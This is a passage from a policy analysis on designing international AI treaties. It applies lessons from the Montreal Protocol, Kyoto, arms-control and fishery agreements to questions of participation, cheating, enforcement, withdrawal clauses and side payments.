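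More states may develop frontier AI than the few that do now, because more countries will be able to build a dangerous model as better algorithms reduce the computing power it needs. If two more states reached the frontier, the same three would sign and the other two would stay out.

The model also assumes that each state's effort adds the same benefit. This is roughly right for sulphur but perhaps not for AI, where one reckless developer might endanger everyone. If states were protected only when all of them held back, any state that left would lose its own protection, so every member would have a reason to stay, even in a treaty with a hundred members. But the treaty would collapse if even one government thought the danger was exaggerated.

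### What a secret lead is worth

A state that secretly breaks a training limit keeps what it would have given up by complying and also gains a lead over its rivals. Let *g* be the value of that lead in each period until the others notice. Cooperation then ends for good, and everyone gets 0.

Each of the three members gets 1 per period by keeping its promise. If a member values the next period's payoff at 0.9 of this period's (the discount factor), continuing to keep its promise is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A member that cheats gets 4 + *g* per period, because the other two are still keeping their promises.

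| Periods before the others notice | Value of cheating | Cheating pays if *g* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + *g* | 6 |
| 2 | 1.9 × (4 + *g*) | about 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.71 × (4 + *g*) | about −0.3 |

One extra period of secrecy reduces the lead a state needs for cheating to be worthwhile by almost four-fifths. With three periods, cheating is worthwhile even for a state that gains no lead.

One of Barrett's main conclusions is that if members can deter each other from leaving a treaty, they can also deter cheating, because the worst a cheat can do is behave as if it had left. But he assumes that every state can see what the others do. Harstad points out that the other members keep their promises until they notice a breach, which makes compliance harder to secure than participation. A government that wanted to race ahead in AI would therefore do better to sign a training limit and cheat than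 to refuse openly, which would free its rivals to race too.

These thresholds are sensitive to the assumptions. With a discount factor of 0.8, staying is worth only 5, and cheating for one period is better than staying whenever *g* exceeds 1. A government that expects AI to settle the balance of power within a few years might discount later periods that heavily. Cheating would be more attractive still if the lead lasted after the others noticed. Fear of an open race would make cheating less attractive. If each state's payoff from the race were −1 per period instead of 0, *g* would have to exceed 15 for one period of cheating to be better than staying.

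The example also treats a period as a fixed length of time. If a training run takes a month and inspectors need a year to find it, the row that applies may be well below the third row of the table.

### Do demanding treaties have fewer members?

Models like these suggest that negotiators must choose between a demanding treaty with few members and an undemanding one with many. *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) tested this on 211 environmental treaties open to every country. It counted the states that had ratified each treaty by 2006 and adjusted for how long the treaty had been open.

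| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant at the 5 per cent level |
|---|---|---|
| Quantified targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |
| A global rather than a domestic public good | −45% | Yes |

Governments seem to have avoided treaties with firm targets but not those with monitoring or enforcement. Treaties that offered financial or technical help attracted many more members. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that negotiators do not always have to weaken a treaty to get states to join.

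That conclusion is too optimistic for an AI treaty with real inspections. The study recorded only whether a treaty mentioned monitoring or enforcement, and acknowledges that many such clauses may have been too weak to discourage governments from joining. It also leaves out treaties that negotiators abandoned because governments would not accept inspection.

The result for targets has a different weakness. The study codes the Kyoto Protocol as a treaty with quantified targets, although most of the states that ratified it had none. From Kyoto's features, the statistical model predicts 64 ratifications, but 109 states had ratified it. Gilligan argued in 2004 that the conflict between depth and membership disappears when each state can have its own level of obligation. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade regime, notes that the few comparisons across treaties are consistent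 with this. For a training limit, varying the obligations by state would help bring in states with small AI industries, but the United States and China would still have to accept strict ones.

By contrast, Bellelli and colleagues report that Leinaweaver examined 55 regional and global agreements and found that those with precise targets attracted more ratifications, perhaps because the commitments looked more credible. Agreements that required a minimum number of members before taking effect also attracted more, as the lake example would suggest.

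### Which states ratify

In Bellelli and colleagues' survey, every study that tested the question found that democracies ratify environmental treaties more readily than other states. Countries where more domestic institutions could block ratification were slower to join the Kyoto Protocol, and a study of 220 treaties found that states whose constitutions require more than a simple majority in parliament were less likely to ratify.

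*Who Ratifies Environmental Treaties and Why?* (Roberts, Parks and Vásquez, 2004) compared 192 countries' ratification records on 22 treaties. The best single predictor of ratification was the number of non-governmental organisations in a country. Countries that depended on a few exports ratified fewer treaties, mainly because they had fewer such organisations and less accountable governments. Environmental vulnerability made almost no difference once the analysis included these factors. If the same is true of AI, exposure to the danger will not by itself lead a state to join a treaty.

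The number of organisations may partly reflect wealth and political freedom, so founding more of them might not produce more ratifications. These studies also count every state equally, but an agreement to limit AI training could have 150 members and still fail without the United States or China. The finding about parliamentary majorities is the most useful here, because the United States needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting to ratify a treaty.

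### The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol penalized non-members by restricting trade with them. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Members later extended the import ban to products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could get an exemption by showing that it kept to the treaty's limits.

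The ban was meant to discourage companies from moving CFC factories to countries outside the treaty and to press those countries to join. Suppose that members of the ten-state treaty stop trading with outsiders, and that a state loses 1 for each trading partner it loses. When all ten belong, a state that leaves gets 18 from the others' efforts but loses 9 in trade. That leaves it with 9, less than the 15 it gets as a member, so it stays. Each of the other nine would lose only 1 by refusing to trade with it, so this threat is much easier to believe than a threat to abandon the treaty.

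A trade ban does little for a treaty with few members. Suppose only three states belong and each lost trading partner subtracts 1 from a state's payoff. An outsider gains 6 from the members' efforts and loses three partners, which leaves it with 3. If it joined as the fourth member, it would gain 3 but lose six partners, which would leave it with −3. Joining becomes the better choice only once seven states belong. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators addressed this problem by delaying entry into force until at least eleven states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified.

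### How much did the trade ban achieve?

The protocol had 46 members when it entered into force in 1989, and another 151 joined later. In *Lessons for Climate Action* (2024), Greg Bertelsen, who heads a group that campaigns for climate tariffs, credits limits on market access for much of this growth. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) calls the trade restrictions a significant incentive, and Barrett says that they deterred free riding. None of these sources measures how many states would have joined without the restrictions.

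China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, soon after the import ban began and soon after the parties agreed on a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. The timing therefore does not show whether the ban or the fund led them to join. The Stimson Center gives the fund as a reason why China joined. The ban and the fund may have worked together, since access to foreign markets is worth more to a country that can afford the technology needed to keep it.

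*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* compares 647 agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015. Those with more trade restrictions gained more new members after entering into force, and their parties amended them more often. But negotiators probably write trade rules mainly for treaties about widely traded goods, and such treaties might attract more members anyway. Beron and colleagues (2003), cited in the study, dispute whether the trade measures made the Montreal Protocol more attractive. The ban plausibly helped, but the evidence that it did is weaker than the ban's reputation suggests.

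The convention on Atlantic tuna is a more direct example because the affected companies and their demands are easy to identify. It restricts imports of fish caught by ships registered in non-member countries. Owners of those ships pressed their governments to join, and Belize, Honduras, Panama, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Sierra Leone all reformed their fisheries practices and joined. But tuna is also Young's example of a badly managed stock, so the restrictions brought in members without making the treaty effective.

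### The fur seal treaty of 1911

In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan, and Britain (on behalf of Canada) agreed to protect the fur seals of the North Pacific. The seals bred on a few islands that belonged to the first three countries. Hunters on land could pick out young males that the herd could spare, while hunters at sea also shot females and lost many of the seals they killed.

The North Pacific Fur Seal Convention of 1911 banned commercial seal hunting at sea, and the governments that owned the breeding islands gave the other members a share of their skins. Members also refused to import skins without official marks. A ship under a non-member's flag could still hunt seals, but it would have had trouble selling the skins because Britain was a member and London was the centre of the trade. The herd on the American islands had fallen to a few hundred thousand at most before the treaty,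 and it grew to more than a million by the early 1940s. The treaty ended in 1941, after Japan withdrew.

The agreement had few members, a closed market and shared profits, so it is impossible to tell from its success alone which of these mattered most. Still, it shows that a small group of rivals can maintain a treaty for three decades, since Russia and Japan had been at war only six years before they signed it. But the members had a valuable herd to share, and none could use sealskins to gain a military advantage over the others.

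### Chips, cloud access and markets

Restricting access to AI chips looks like a promising way to press states to join a treaty, as restricting access to the sealskin market was for the fur seal treaty. The Dutch company ASML has long been the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. A few governments acting together could keep large numbers of advanced chips from any state that refused to join.

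Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, though it has loosened and tightened the rules several times. Unlike trade measures in environmental treaties, these export controls are mainly meant to preserve an American lead, and China cannot end them by joining an agreement.

Whether joining exempts a government from the controls matters more than how severe the controls are. Suppose that staying outside a treaty is worth 6 to a government and joining is worth 3, as for a fourth member in Barrett's model. If the members withhold chips worth 5 from outsiders only, staying out is worth 1 and the government joins. If they withhold the chips whether or not it joins, both values fall by 5, to 1 outside and −2 inside, and it stays out.

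The United States could promise to lift its chip controls if China joined a training limit, but China would have to believe the promise, and Washington would have to accept a better-equipped rival. Chips are also what a training limit restricts. A shipment of advanced chips would increase what China could gain by cheating, whereas refrigerators did not help new members of the Montreal Protocol break its rules. The offer would be safer if the chips came with monitoring equipment.

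Chip controls may also become less effective over time. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban cost non-members more as more countries joined, but a state that cannot buy foreign chips has a strong reason to develop its own. Once it has done so, neither the controls nor an offer to lift them will give it much reason to join an agreement.

In October 2026 China drafted its own export controls on AI technology. The two countries could therefore each agree to relax some restrictions in return for the other doing the same, which is easier to negotiate than asking one side to give up its advantage first.

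Cloud access is a more flexible reward than chips. A provider that rents out computing power keeps the hardware, can see roughly how much each customer uses, and can cut off access within hours or restore it just as quickly when a state joins. Cloud access would suit countries that want to use AI but cannot build large data centres. It would not persuade China, which would be unwise to let its main rival control the computers it depends on.

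Conditions on market access might influence AI companies. Harstad considers market access and freer trade to be among the few incentives that governments can realistically use, since sanctions are costly and large payments are politically difficult. Members of a testing agreement could bar a model from sale in their markets until it had passed the shared tests, wherever its developer was based. A company that depended on foreign customers would then have good reason to comply, and perhaps to lobby its government to join. Sales restrictions would not give the same incentive to a state that wanted a model for its own military.

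A sales ban would be harder to use to enforce a training limit. Customs officers could recognise a refrigerator that contained CFCs, but the parties to the Montreal Protocol decided that it was not feasible to ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with them. A model trained with more computing power than the limit allows presents the same difficulty, because its answers do not reveal how it was trained.

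An agreement to share alerts hardly needs trade measures to encourage participation. A government can limit its warnings to its partners, so a state that stays out misses the main benefit, whereas it would still get the cleaner air produced by an environmental treaty.

Chip restrictions would do more to stop developers from moving to countries outside a training limit than to persuade a rival country to join it. If the United States and China had already agreed to a cap for their own reasons, they could jointly refuse to supply large numbers of chips to any country that had not. A developer that wanted to avoid the cap would then have few places to go. The two governments would have to apply the restrictions to their own allies until those allies joined, as the members of the Montreal Protocol did with theirs.

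## Enforcement, help with compliance, and withdrawal

A state that has joined a treaty can still break it or leave. Suppose one of the four states on the lake stops treating its sewage. If its treatment plant has broken down and it can't afford repairs, a fine will leave it with less money for them. Sending engineers won't help if the state switched the plant off to save 3 million dollars a year. Since the early 1990s, lawyers and political scientists have argued over how often states break treaties because they can't comply and how often because they choose not to.

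### The case for managing compliance

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that states rarely breach treaties deliberately. It assumes that states tend to keep their treaties, and admits that nobody can prove this. A researcher would have to decide, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But the assumption is plausible, because governments need not sign treaties that do not suit them. Once a treaty is in force, officials follow it by routine, since they do not have time to reassess the pros and cons of every rule. Most officials also feel obliged to obey the law.

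If states usually mean to comply, most breaches need another explanation, and Chayes and Chayes point to ambiguous rules, lack of capacity and the time that large economic changes take. To show why capacity matters, they note that any government can obey a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests by not testing, but to cut sulphur emissions it has to pass laws, employ inspectors and change what power companies do. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half the members had fully reported their use of CFCs, and most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help.

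Punishment does little to solve problems like these, and Chayes and Chayes add that sanctions are costly, hard to organise and may not work. The management school, as its critics call it, prefers technical assistance, openness and better ways of settling disputes. It also accepts some breaches as long as the treaty's basic bargain survives, much as police ignore drivers who go slightly over the speed limit.

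A government can exploit an ambiguous rule. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from testing components of space-based missile defences. In the 1980s, a Pentagon legal unit decided which American tests the treaty allowed, using classified rules that Soviet lawyers had not seen.

The Soviet Union broke the same treaty more plainly by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The treaty allowed such radars only at the edge of a country. The United States had not reacted to earlier radars as far as 400 kilometres inland, and some observers thought its silence encouraged the Soviet Union to go further. The United States stayed in the treaty but linked the dispute to progress on future arms control. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes use the case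 to show that a treaty can survive a serious violation. The case also suggests that a state is more likely to correct a deliberate breach when it stands to lose something by refusing.

### Do states comply because treaties ask little?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but deny that this makes enforcement unnecessary. Governments choose what to put in a treaty and rarely spend years negotiating rules they expect to break, so high compliance may only show that the rules were easy to follow. The paper's analogy is a school board member who finds that orchestras that cut their rehearsals by 75 per cent make no more mistakes in concerts than the others. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras that rehearsed less may have chosen easier music.

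What matters, in their view, is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Let *G* be what a state gains by cheating before the others react, *L* what it loses in each period of punishment, and *δ* the discount factor. A punishment of *k* periods deters cheating if

*G* < *L* × (*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ᵏ)

As a treaty gets deeper, *G* grows faster than *L*, so the punishment has to last longer. In Downs and colleagues' example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. To sustain a 5 per cent cut, they need to threaten only two periods of punishment. But with a discount factor of 0.95, a cheat loses at most 19 times *L* even if the punishment never ends, so the deepest cut that the threat can sustain is about 37 per cent.

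The argument applies only where states gain by cheating, and Downs and colleagues concede that it "fizzles" if such situations are uncommon. Their best evidence is from trade. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the early 1990s, they also made it harder for a violator to block retaliation. Many arms control treaties had no enforcement, but they also required little. The 1979 SALT II treaty, for example, would have let each side increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent.

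Treaties from the end of the Cold War are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain, because the superpowers agreed to cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent with little provision for enforcement. They reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so the cuts were less of a departure than they looked. That may be true, but a theory is difficult to test if its main counterexamples can be explained away like this.

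### What the regimes database shows

The International Regimes Database records whether each regime leaned towards management or enforcement, how deep or dense its rules were, and whether they were legally binding. The table gives Breitmeier and colleagues' average correlations, calculated the same way as those for malignancy.

| Feature of the regime | Compliance that the regime caused | Improvement in the problem that the regime caused |
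|---|---|---|
| Management rather than enforcement | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| Deep or dense rules | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Legally binding rules | 0.05 | −0.27 |

Management and enforcement did about equally well. When Breitmeier and colleagues estimated the influence of several factors at once, they could not tell which approach worked better, mainly because the estimates were imprecise. They estimated that one step towards management multiplied the odds of high compliance by 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.07 to 54. The database therefore doesn't show that the choice is unimportant. Hoffman and colleagues' finding in favour of enforcement is also inconclusive, because it rests on only two treaties outside trade and finance.

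The result for deep and dense rules is much stronger. In models with several factors, each step up the scale multiplied the odds of high compliance by between 4 and 10, and the odds of a large contribution to solving the problem by between 2 and 4. This seems to contradict Downs and colleagues, who would expect deeper rules to be harder to keep. But the database's compliance score is how well states obeyed the rules multiplied by how much the regime influenced them, so a shallow treaty that states obey without effort scores low. Success may also lead to deeper and denser rules, because regimes often add rules as they mature.

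Another figure from the same database fits the argument of Downs and colleagues less well. In 52 of 80 instances in which states met or exceeded a regime's requirements, experts judged that the regime had a large influence on their behaviour. If the experts were right, much of the compliance went beyond what states would have done anyway.

Regimes with legally binding rules contributed less to solving their problems. In the fuller models, each step towards more binding rules was associated with about 70 per cent lower odds of a large contribution. Making a rule binding is unlikely to make it less useful, so the probable explanation is selection, with governments growing more reluctant to make rules binding as the rules become more demanding.

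Binding regimes can succeed less often than non-binding ones even if bindingness has no effect. For example, two of ten demanding regimes might be binding, and eight of ten mild ones. If 60 per cent of demanding regimes and 20 per cent of mild ones succeed, whether or not they are binding, then 28 per cent of the binding regimes will succeed, compared with 52 per cent of the non-binding ones.

Breitmeier and colleagues suggest this explanation, but they found only weak evidence that binding rules were shallower, and the negative result persisted when their models included depth. Either the database measures depth too roughly, or there is another cause as well. Governments might, for instance, insist on binding rules where they trust each other least. The finding suggests that being legally binding is not a reliable sign that an agreement will work, but it is no reason to prefer a voluntary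 AI agreement.

### Montreal's procedure and the former Soviet states

The Montreal Protocol's non-compliance procedure combines help with threats. A committee of ten parties considers cases raised by other parties, by the secretariat or by a state that is itself struggling to comply. The full meeting of the parties can then offer assistance, issue a caution or suspend some of the state's rights under the treaty, including those that concern trade and funding.

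The committee's first cases were mostly about missing data. According to *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996), it asked 16 states that had persistently failed to report to explain why. Four did not cooperate, but half of those questioned brought data to the meeting or sent it shortly before. Victor thinks that money for collecting data did even more to improve reporting by developing countries. The one threat to remove a country's funding, made against Mauritania, got results almost immediately.

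In 1995 five states from the former Soviet bloc, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine, told the other parties that they expected trouble complying. Russia could not meet the January 1996 deadline for ending its production and use of CFCs and some related chemicals. Werksman (1996) explains in *Compliance and Transition* that Russia's case was by far the most important because it accounted for over 60 per cent of the region's consumption and was the main supplier to at least 20 countries. The Soviet Union had accepted the duties of a rich industrial state, and Russia inherited them while its economy was collapsing.

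The parties restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, over its objections, and recommended that it receive funding. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, provided the money on the condition that the committee approve Russia's plan for returning to compliance. Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, almost five years late.

Russia failed to comply mostly because it lacked the capacity, as the management school would expect, and Werksman stresses that it never rejected the treaty's aims. But the remedy combined help with conditions and a limit on exports, and the collapse of Russian industry also reduced demand for CFCs, so the case cannot show which of these worked. Victor reports that some parties were reluctant to accept a stronger procedure because they doubted they could meet the treaty's strict limits, which supports Downs and colleagues.

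The procedure is still in use. The Montreal Protocol Implementation Committee's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) covers the committee's seventy-sixth meeting, held in Bangkok in July.

### Kyoto's penalties and Canada's exit

On paper, the Kyoto Protocol was tougher. Its compliance committee had one branch for giving advice and another for enforcement. An industrialised country that exceeded its emissions limit had to make up the excess in the next period with a further 30 per cent on top, and it lost the right to sell emission permits. If its limit was 100 million tonnes and it emitted 120 million, its next limit would fall by

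1.3 × 20 = 26 million tonnes

The penalty was weak because each country negotiated its own next limit. A government that expected to lose 26 million tonnes could hold out for a limit of 126 million instead of 100 million, or refuse to accept a limit at all. The protocol also required an amendment to make any penalty legally binding, and the parties never adopted that amendment.

The committee had more success with smaller matters. In 2008 it suspended Greece from trading permits because of problems with the country's system for estimating emissions. Greece wanted to trade and could fix the problems at little expense. It did so and regained its rights about seven months later.

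Canada had promised that its emissions would average 6 per cent below the 1990 level from 2008 to 2012. By 2009 they were about 17 per cent above the 1990 level, and the government estimated that buying enough foreign permits to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. In December 2011 it gave the required year's notice of withdrawal. Canada left on December 15, 2012, 16 days before the end of the period, so the committee never had a final emissions total on which to base a penalty.

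Help would have made little difference to Canada, which was rich and had a competent civil service. It is also unclear whether the penalty drove Canada out, because most of the expense came from the target itself, and Canada's largest trading partner, the United States, had never joined. But the case does show that when a penalty applies only to members, a government will accept it only if leaving would be worse. Russia wanted money and export markets that depended on its standing in the ozone treaty, while Canada gave up almost nothing by leaving Kyoto.

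### What remains after withdrawal

The Paris Agreement has no penalties, yet the United States has left it twice. It withdrew in November 2020, rejoined three months later, and withdrew again in January 2026. No other party has left, according to Finke, so one powerful state's exit does not necessarily make an agreement collapse. But parties can stay in an agreement with no penalties while doing little. Finke reports that only 57 of 194 parties had submitted their new climate plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline.

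Leaving a treaty does not end every legal duty on the same subject. In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that customary international law, which applies to states whether or not they have joined a particular treaty, requires them to take reasonable care to prevent significant harm to the climate and to cooperate with each other. A state that breaches these duties may have to stop the harmful conduct and, in some circumstances, pay compensation. The reasoning covers a state that has left the Paris Agreement, although that state no longer has to submit a new target every five years.

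Advisory opinions are not binding, and neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general jurisdiction. By analogy, a state might have a duty under customary international law to prevent AI systems on its territory from doing serious harm abroad. But that duty would not specify a cap on training compute, so a government that withdrew from an agreement setting such a cap would in practice be free of it.

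### When would AI breaches be deliberate?

| Agreement | Breaches from incapacity or unclear rules | Breaches by choice |
|---|---|---|
| Alert agreement | A company does not tell its government, or officials cannot decide whether an incident is serious enough to report | A government hides an accident in a military system |
| Testing agreement | A public institute lacks the staff or equipment to keep up with new models | A government withholds a bad result or passes a favoured company's model |
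| Training limit | Regulators overlook a run split between data centres, or the rules do not say which stages of training count | A government conducts or permits a secret run above the cap |

Most early failures of an alert agreement would probably come from unclear rules and poor communication with companies, so practice alerts and a shared definition of a serious incident would help more than sanctions. The same is true of testing, at least until the institutes have enough staff and access. But under any agreement, a government could claim confusion to hide a decision not to comply, as the Pentagon's secret rules suggest.

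The United States and China could rarely claim convincingly that they were unable to comply with a training limit, because both have capable governments and only a few developers that could exceed the limit by much. A training run 10 per cent over the limit might result from a counting error, and the parties could treat it as a minor violation. A run at ten times the limit would almost certainly be deliberate. Smaller members might lack the experts to supervise a data centre, and the other parties could lend them some.

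### What the two great powers could do to each other

A threatened sanction deters a country only if that country believes the threat. Some researchers propose giving the parties electronic keys to each other's AI hardware, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. Finke assumes that no such system exists, and thinks a great power's main reason to comply would then be its reputation. But reputation matters only to a state that still expects to need partners, and it is uncertain how much a country with advanced AI would gain from trading with countries that lack it.

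If China failed to report an incident, the United States could stop sending alerts in return. The threat is believable because the United States would lose little by carrying it out, but doing so would be unwise if an escaped American system might spread to Chinese networks and then return. The sales bans that could support a testing agreement would have very little effect between the United States and China, because the leading American developers already don't offer their models in China.

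The strongest economic threats are American restrictions on chips and Chinese restrictions on rare earths. Both governments have used these restrictions, so each would believe the other's threat. The difficulty is making them severe enough. Suppose a secret training run brings a lead worth 12 units, sanctions would take 2 units a year from the violator, and the chance of detection is one half. The expected loss is then 1 unit a year, so the sanctions would have to last more than 12 years to deter the run, even if the violator did not discount future losses. Few governments would keep up costly sanctions for that long.

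Each state could also threaten to resume large training runs itself. This is the most believable threat, because a government that discovers its rival racing ahead will want to catch up anyway. Arms control provides a precedent: the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, a nuclear weapons treaty. But carrying out the threat would bring back the danger the limit was meant to prevent.

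The response to Krasnoyarsk is a more promising model. The Soviet Union wanted further arms control agreements, so the United States could withhold them without abandoning the existing treaty. An AI agreement built in stages would give each side similar leverage. If China delayed inspections, for example, the United States could postpone the next relaxation of its chip controls. That might be enough to deter a late report or a refused inspection, but probably not a training run expected to give a decisive lead.

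### Designing the exit

Finke reviewed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specifies the conditions under which its limits would become unnecessary. Their exit provisions mainly cover a state that wants to leave early. A limit on AI training needs both kinds of provision, because it also delays the benefits of AI.

The conditions for raising the cap are hard to choose. A fixed date is easy to verify but unrelated to risk, and developers could spend the last months preparing to advance quickly once the cap rises. The parties could wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the cap might stage one. Progress in safety research would be a more accurate measure, though experts do not agree on how much is enough. Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. If the parties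 could not agree on them within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it expire. A government that wants to race could end the agreement simply by rejecting every proposal and then refusing the extension.

He would also let a state withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. For example, a country outside the treaty that has been far behind might acquire enough chips for a training run at the cap and start to build a data centre. He wants members to have time to leave and stay ahead of it, so the notice should be no longer than the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. About 70 per cent of the 86 agreements in a study he cites required more notice than that.

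The reasoning holds for an outsider that must first build data centres, but a member may already have large ones running existing models. With the 10,000 chips in the earlier example, a withdrawing member could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations 29 days after its notice period ended. Its rivals would have about five months' warning in total, provided that inspections continued throughout the notice period and the member did not start the run early.

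Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could develop frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships and allowed nobody to leave for about 14 years. But Downs and colleagues describe that treaty as the one with the most compliance problems in arms control. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. Finke also accepts that a state with too little freedom under an agreement is more likely to violate it. Secretly violating a training limit would be worse than openly leaving the agreement, because the other parties could at least respond to an exit. Including the clause would therefore be safer.

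An AI treaty should say that a state that suspends its withdrawal has to begin the full four-month notice period again if it later decides to leave. In 1993 North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, then suspended the notice a day before it took effect. Ten years later it declared that only one day of the notice period remained.

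## Side payments

Russia stopped making CFCs partly because an international fund helped pay for the change. Such payments can also bring in a state that would otherwise lose by joining a treaty. Suppose cleaning up a river would cost an upstream state $3 million a year and benefit only the downstream state, by $5 million a year. Any annual payment between $3 million and $5 million from the downstream state to the upstream state would leave both better off.

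A side payment is money, technology or another benefit that a state receives in return for joining or complying. If compliance costs the recipient *c* and brings it a benefit of *b*, and the payers together gain *B*, a payment *P* can work when

*c* − *b* ≤ *P* ≤ *B*

Differentiated obligations give some states, such as developing countries under Kyoto, lighter duties or later deadlines. States receive general aid whether or not they join a treaty, so the aid gives them no reason to sign.

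### How the Multilateral Fund works

The Montreal Protocol combines side payments with differentiated obligations. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled chemicals per person could delay compliance by ten years. Since 1991 the Multilateral Fund has also paid their "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs of switching to other chemicals.

Suppose a refrigerator factory spends 900,000 dollars on equipment that works without CFCs. It would have spent 300,000 of this on replacing worn-out machines anyway. The substitute adds 50,000 a year to its running costs, and the fund has agreed to cover two years of that. The grant is then

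900,000 − 300,000 + 2 × 50,000 = 700,000 dollars

A committee with equal numbers of members from developing and industrialised countries approves the spending. It refused to pay for converting equipment installed after July 1995, so nobody could profit by building a polluting factory and then collecting a grant to convert it. Industrialised countries contribute in proportion to their UN dues, which makes it harder for any of them to leave the others to pay.

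### What the money bought

According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, donors had pledged 5.14 billion dollars by 2025, and the fund had approved 4.49 billion of that for spending and paid out 3.90 billion. By June 2026 it had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries. The fund reports a phase-out of 510,094 tonnes, weighted by how much each chemical harms the ozone layer. It therefore paid out about 7,600 dollars per tonne, but the tonnage adds production to consumption, so a tonne that developing countries both made and used may count twice.

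The fund also puts its cost at 7 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent kept out of the atmosphere. In this figure, the fund seems to take credit for all the emissions that developing countries avoided, including any cuts they would have made without it.

Developing countries no longer use CFCs and are ahead of schedule in phasing out HCFCs, an early group of substitutes, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025). Nobody has a good estimate of how much of this progress they would have made without the payments. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions gave exporters another reason to switch, and substitutes became cheaper over time.

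Many companies had switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to phase these down too, and companies that had already converted became eligible for a second grant. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that the fund has approved first-stage plans for 91 countries at a cost of 174.5 million dollars, and that developing countries' production and consumption of HFCs began to fall in 2023.

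Donors have become less generous. An expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The previous three-year budget was just under $1 billion, the largest ever, according to IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. The fund had been spending slowly, so a smaller budget may do limited harm. But a state that accepts costly duties in return for future payments risks the payers losing interest.

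### Paying factories to destroy HFC-23

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate about 14,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, a factory in a developing country could earn credits by destroying the gas. Industrialised countries bought the credits and counted them towards their own targets.

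The Ecologist (2010) puts the cost of destroying HFC-23 at as little as 20 cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credits sold for an average of about 16 dollars between 2005 and 2008. On those figures, a factory could spend 2,800 dollars to destroy a tonne of HFC-23 and sell the credits for 224,000 dollars. If it produced 3 tonnes of HFC-23 as waste for every 100 tonnes of refrigerant, the credits would bring a profit of about 6,600 dollars per tonne of refrigerant, probably more than the refrigerant sold for.

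*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider 2011) found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 during periods when they could not claim credits for it. How much HCFC-22 they made also seemed to depend mainly on the CDM's rules. Some of the credited emission cuts were therefore probably not real, and the CDM rewarded production of HCFC-22, which the Montreal Protocol requires countries to phase out.

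The problem also occurred outside developing countries. According to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that Russian plants produced dramatically more waste gas after a related Kyoto scheme began crediting its destruction in 2008.

The Multilateral Fund pays the extra cost of giving up a chemical, so a factory gains little by using more of it. Kyoto's schemes paid a market price for each tonne of waste that a factory destroyed, so factories earned more by producing more waste to destroy. Reports of destruction can also be false. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Emissions of one of the worst greenhouse gases* describes research that found no sign in the atmosphere of the cuts in HFC-23 that countries had reported since 2015. Either the cuts had not happened, or factories were making HCFC-22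 without reporting it, or both. The gap between reported and measured emissions remained in November 2026, when the ozone treaty's parties asked their scientific panel for more analysis.

### Salt in the Rhine

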